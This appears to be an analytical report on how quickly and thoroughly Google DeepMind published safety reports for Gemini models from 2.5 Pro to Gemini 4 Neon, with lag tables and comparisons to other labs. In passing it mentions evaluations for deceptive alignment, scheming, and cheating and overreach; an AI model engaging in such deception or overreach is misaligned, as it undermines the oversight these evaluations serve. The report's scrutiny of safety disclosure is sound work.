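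Thomas Woodside, an expert quoted in Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025), pointed out that Google had last published dangerous capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. Google had also just announced a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without a report. Another expert, Wildeford, said the Gemini 2.5 report was so thin and late that it was impossible to verify whether Google was keeping its safety promises.

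Google then filled in much of what was missing. While the model was still in preview, it expanded the card to 17 pages, eight of them on severe risks. The technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, is dated June 17, the day Google made the model generally available, though Fortune reported that it came out in late June. By then Google had disclosed that it had tested the model for cyberattack, CBRN, AI research and deceptive alignment and had concluded that it reached no CCL.

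The argument continued on August 29, when the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public." PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 parliamentarians from more than ten parties. According to TIME, the signatories included former defense secretary Des Browne and digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron, and argued that the March release "sets a dangerous precedent."

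The letter asked Google to do three things:

- define deployment as the point when the public can first use a model
- publish safety evaluation reports on a set timeline for every future release
- name the government agencies and other outside groups that test each model, and say when they tested it

Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It also told TIME, after avoiding the question in April, that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Britain's AI Security Institute only after the March 25 release. The institute's tests therefore could not have informed the decision to release the model.

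### Google's defense and the wording of its promises

Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate." It argued that the model was still experimental, and later that it was a preview, and said it would publish a fuller report "once per model family."

The first part is weak. In the White House commitments of 2023, Google promised reports on significant new *public* releases, with no exception for experiments. A criminal looking for help could use the experimental version as easily as a finished one. Google was also making the model widely available to American college students by mid-April, as Kahn and Nolan noted, so it can hardly have regarded the release as a small trial.

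The label can also mean that a model never gets a card, rather than getting one late. Google DeepMind's index has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, the company released it "as an experimental model only." Gemini 2.0 Pro may not have been powerful enough to fall under the White House pledge, but a company that applied the same rule to a more dangerous model could leave it undocumented for as long as the company called it experimental.

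Better arguments for reporting once per family are that its models often have much in common and that a long report on a preview may be out of date by the time the final version is ready. But Google promised reports on releases, not families, and a later model can be more dangerous than an earlier one. Bankston raised this problem for fine-tuned versions, such as those adapted for coding or cybersecurity, because they can behave very differently from the original model.

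A detailed card for every model would largely solve this, and the expanded Gemini 2.5 Pro card came close. The White House pledge calls for reports to cover dangerous capability results, as far as it is responsible to publish them, as well as significant limits on the model's performance, effects on society such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The six-page version of the card fell short on dangerous capabilities, but the expanded version, with eight pages on severe risks, probably met that part of the pledge.

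None of these promises sets a deadline, so read literally, a report published three weeks or three months after a model's release still satisfies them. This is Google's strongest defense, though the company did not make it in its reported statements. The White House text calls for a report but does not require it on release day. The same is true of the Seoul commitments and of a voluntary code that the G7 group of wealthy democracies agreed on in October 2023, under which Google promised to report publicly on its systems' capabilities and limitations.

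That reading would defeat much of the purpose. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fortune that nobody would rush a car or plane to market and look into its safety later. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because the company said it had done safety tests, and it can change or withdraw a model on its own servers much faster than a manufacturer can recall a car. But users of Gemini 2.5 Pro had only Google's word that any tests had taken place, with nothing like the independent crash tests that car buyers can read.

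The case against Google is strongest on the promise about outside testers. In Seoul, companies promised to explain how, "if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. Google could have kept this promise in April by saying that the British institute had not yet received the model. It did not answer Fortune's questions, and the public learned the answer five months after the release.

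Critics are right that Google's reports were late, but the claim that it broke a promise depends on reading a deadline into texts that lack one. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* argues that Google did break its promise, while acknowledging that the Seoul commitments were voluntary. Google later published a card with Gemini 3 Pro's threshold results on the day that model launched, which is some evidence for the critics because it shows that same-day publication was possible. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model.

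### How long the reports took

The length of a delay depends on the starting date. In the table, "first outside access" means the first announced access for people who wanted to use the model, not for governments or outside evaluators. Lags are in days, and a negative number means the document came first.

| Model | First outside access | General availability | Model card | Fuller report | Card lag, from access / from availability | Report lag, from access / from availability |
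|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 25, 2025 | Jun 17, 2025 | Apr 16, 2025 | Jun 17, 2025 | 22 / −62 | 84 / 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 18, 2025 | Nov 18, 2025 | Nov 18, 2025 | Nov 2025 | 0 / 0 | Probably 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 19, 2026 | Feb 19, 2026 | Feb 19, 2026 | Card refers to Gemini 3 Pro's | 0 / 0 | Not applicable |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Sep 30, 2026 | Oct 13, 2026 | Oct 13, 2026 | Oct 2026 | 13 / 0 | 13 / 0 |
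| Gemini 4 Carbon | Oct 28, 2026 | Nov 10, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Nov 18, 2026 | Nov 18, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

For the two Gemini 3 models, the public launch counts as general availability, although Google offered them to developers as previews.

Google DeepMind's index shows when it last updated each model card, not when it first published it. Using the index date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 27, 2025, would make the lag 94 days instead of 22. Google DeepMind last updated the Gemini 3 Pro card on launch day, so the card must have been public by then. That version also refers readers to the FSF report, which suggests that the report came out with the card or very soon after.

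Argon's card could have appeared before October 13, so the 13-day figure is a maximum. The cover of Argon's Safety and Security Report gives only the month. The report probably came out on October 13, because Dragan and Popa published their companion post on the model's safety that day, two hours after Kavukcuoglu announced that everyone could use the model.

General availability is the worst date from which to measure a safety report's delay. Counted from then, Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card was two months early, so the release that caused the dispute looks better documented than Argon's. The company also decides when to stop calling a model a preview, and the count doesn't start until it does.

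Counting from the first outside access avoids this problem but creates another. Argon's 13-day gap arose because Google first released it to selected defenders, which Google described as a safety measure. If companies were judged only by this gap, Google could have improved its result by skipping the limited release and giving Argon to everyone on September 30, provided that the report was ready. Still, those first users had a version without cyber guardrails, and their employers might have wanted to read about its risks before allowing it on their networks.

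The parliamentarians' proposal to count from the day the public can first use a model works better than either. By that measure, the wait for a model card fell from 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro to none for Gemini 3 Pro and Argon. The wait for a fuller report fell from 84 days in 2025 to probably zero for Argon. The proposal would need a rule for large private releases, though, since a company could give a model to thousands of business customers and say that the public did not have it yet.

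### Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon

Google announced Carbon on October 28, 2026, and gave it first to selected cyber defenders. General access followed on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The limited phase lasted 13 days, the same as Argon's. The version with fewer cyber guardrails remained restricted to the Fairwind Program (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*).

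A copy of the model card index archived on November 23 has no entry for Carbon. If Google had not published a card by then, the lag was at least 26 days from first access and 13 from general availability, which would be worse than Argon's.

But the newest entry in that copy of the index is from November 5, so its text may be older than the archive date and may predate Carbon's general release. In that case, the missing card would fit Google's apparent practice of waiting for general release. Argon's card has the date of its general release, not its limited one, and Google updated the index for another model on November 5 without adding Carbon. Google could also have published Carbon's card at a separate address before listing it, or decided to cover the model in an updated version of Argon's report. The missing entry is a reason to check again, but it isn't enough to show that Google broke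 a promise.

The archived copy doesn't list Neon either. Google announced that model in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) on November 18, five days before the archive date, so the same uncertainty applies.

Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counts Neon as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Four releases spread evenly over that time would be about 16 days apart. At that pace, if model cards came out 22 days after their models, as one did in 2025, Google would usually release its next model before the card for the last one. Outside experts would then be assessing a model that many customers had already replaced.

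Fast releases also make the "once per model family" policy more tempting, and sometimes more reasonable. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, one point above Carbon, and cost about 17 percent less per task. If Neon is no better than Carbon at anything dangerous, a short card stating this and linking to Carbon's results would give readers most of what they need, provided those results were published.

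### How much the reports contain

The Future of Life Institute compared the documents that seven developers had published on their leading models by mid-2025. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it used the longer version of the model card.

| Document | Total pages | Pages on severe risks | Pages on outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 122 | 36 | 2 |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 16 | 5 |
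| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 14.5 | 1 | None listed |

Google's card was short, but the institute rated its level of detail as high for cyberattack, AI research and scheming, and moderate for CBRN. OpenAI's document was almost twice as long, but its rating was lower for cyberattack and no higher in the other three areas. Page counts are therefore a poor guide to quality, although half a page on outside evaluations can't have told readers much. Three of the seven developers, DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI, had reported no dangerous capability tests.

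These ratings are fairly favorable to Google, but the document they rate did not exist when the public got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone deciding in early April 2025 whether to use the model had no safety report to read.

The institute also noted that Google had tested what the model could do in secret but not what it was inclined to do, while Anthropic had published about 30 pages on its model's alignment. The alignment assessment in Google's Argon report, which includes a section on cheating and overreach, partly fills that gap. The report has about four pages on outside tests, eight times as much as the Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

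The *Google Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index from CRFM, a research center at Stanford University, covers openness more broadly, including about training data. Google earned a point for explaining how websites can keep their content out of Gemini's training, but got zero on a question about which of its products supply the most user data for training. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google DeepMind had written that it trained the model partly on data from users of Google products, but it did not name the products. This kind of low score matters for privacy but is weak evidence of whether the dangerous capability tests were sound.

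*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay that covers both Gemini 3 Pro documents, proposes judging a safety report by whether an outside reader can follow its argument from a measured behavior to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. This is a more useful test than length. If a step is missing, the reader gets a summary of the company's judgment and only part of the evidence for it.

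The first Gemini 2.5 Pro card failed this test because it lacked the key measurements. The Gemini 3 Pro documents fail it because they give scores and verdicts but not the cut-offs that link them. For Argon, Google also published evidence about the safeguards, but this still falls short without a definition of acceptable risk.

When a report of more than 90 pages comes out on the same day as the model, nobody outside the company can study it before the public starts using the model. Google could have published most of Argon's report on September 30, when the first defenders got access, and added any later findings on October 13. Outside experts would then have had 13 days to look for mistakes while only vetted users had the model.
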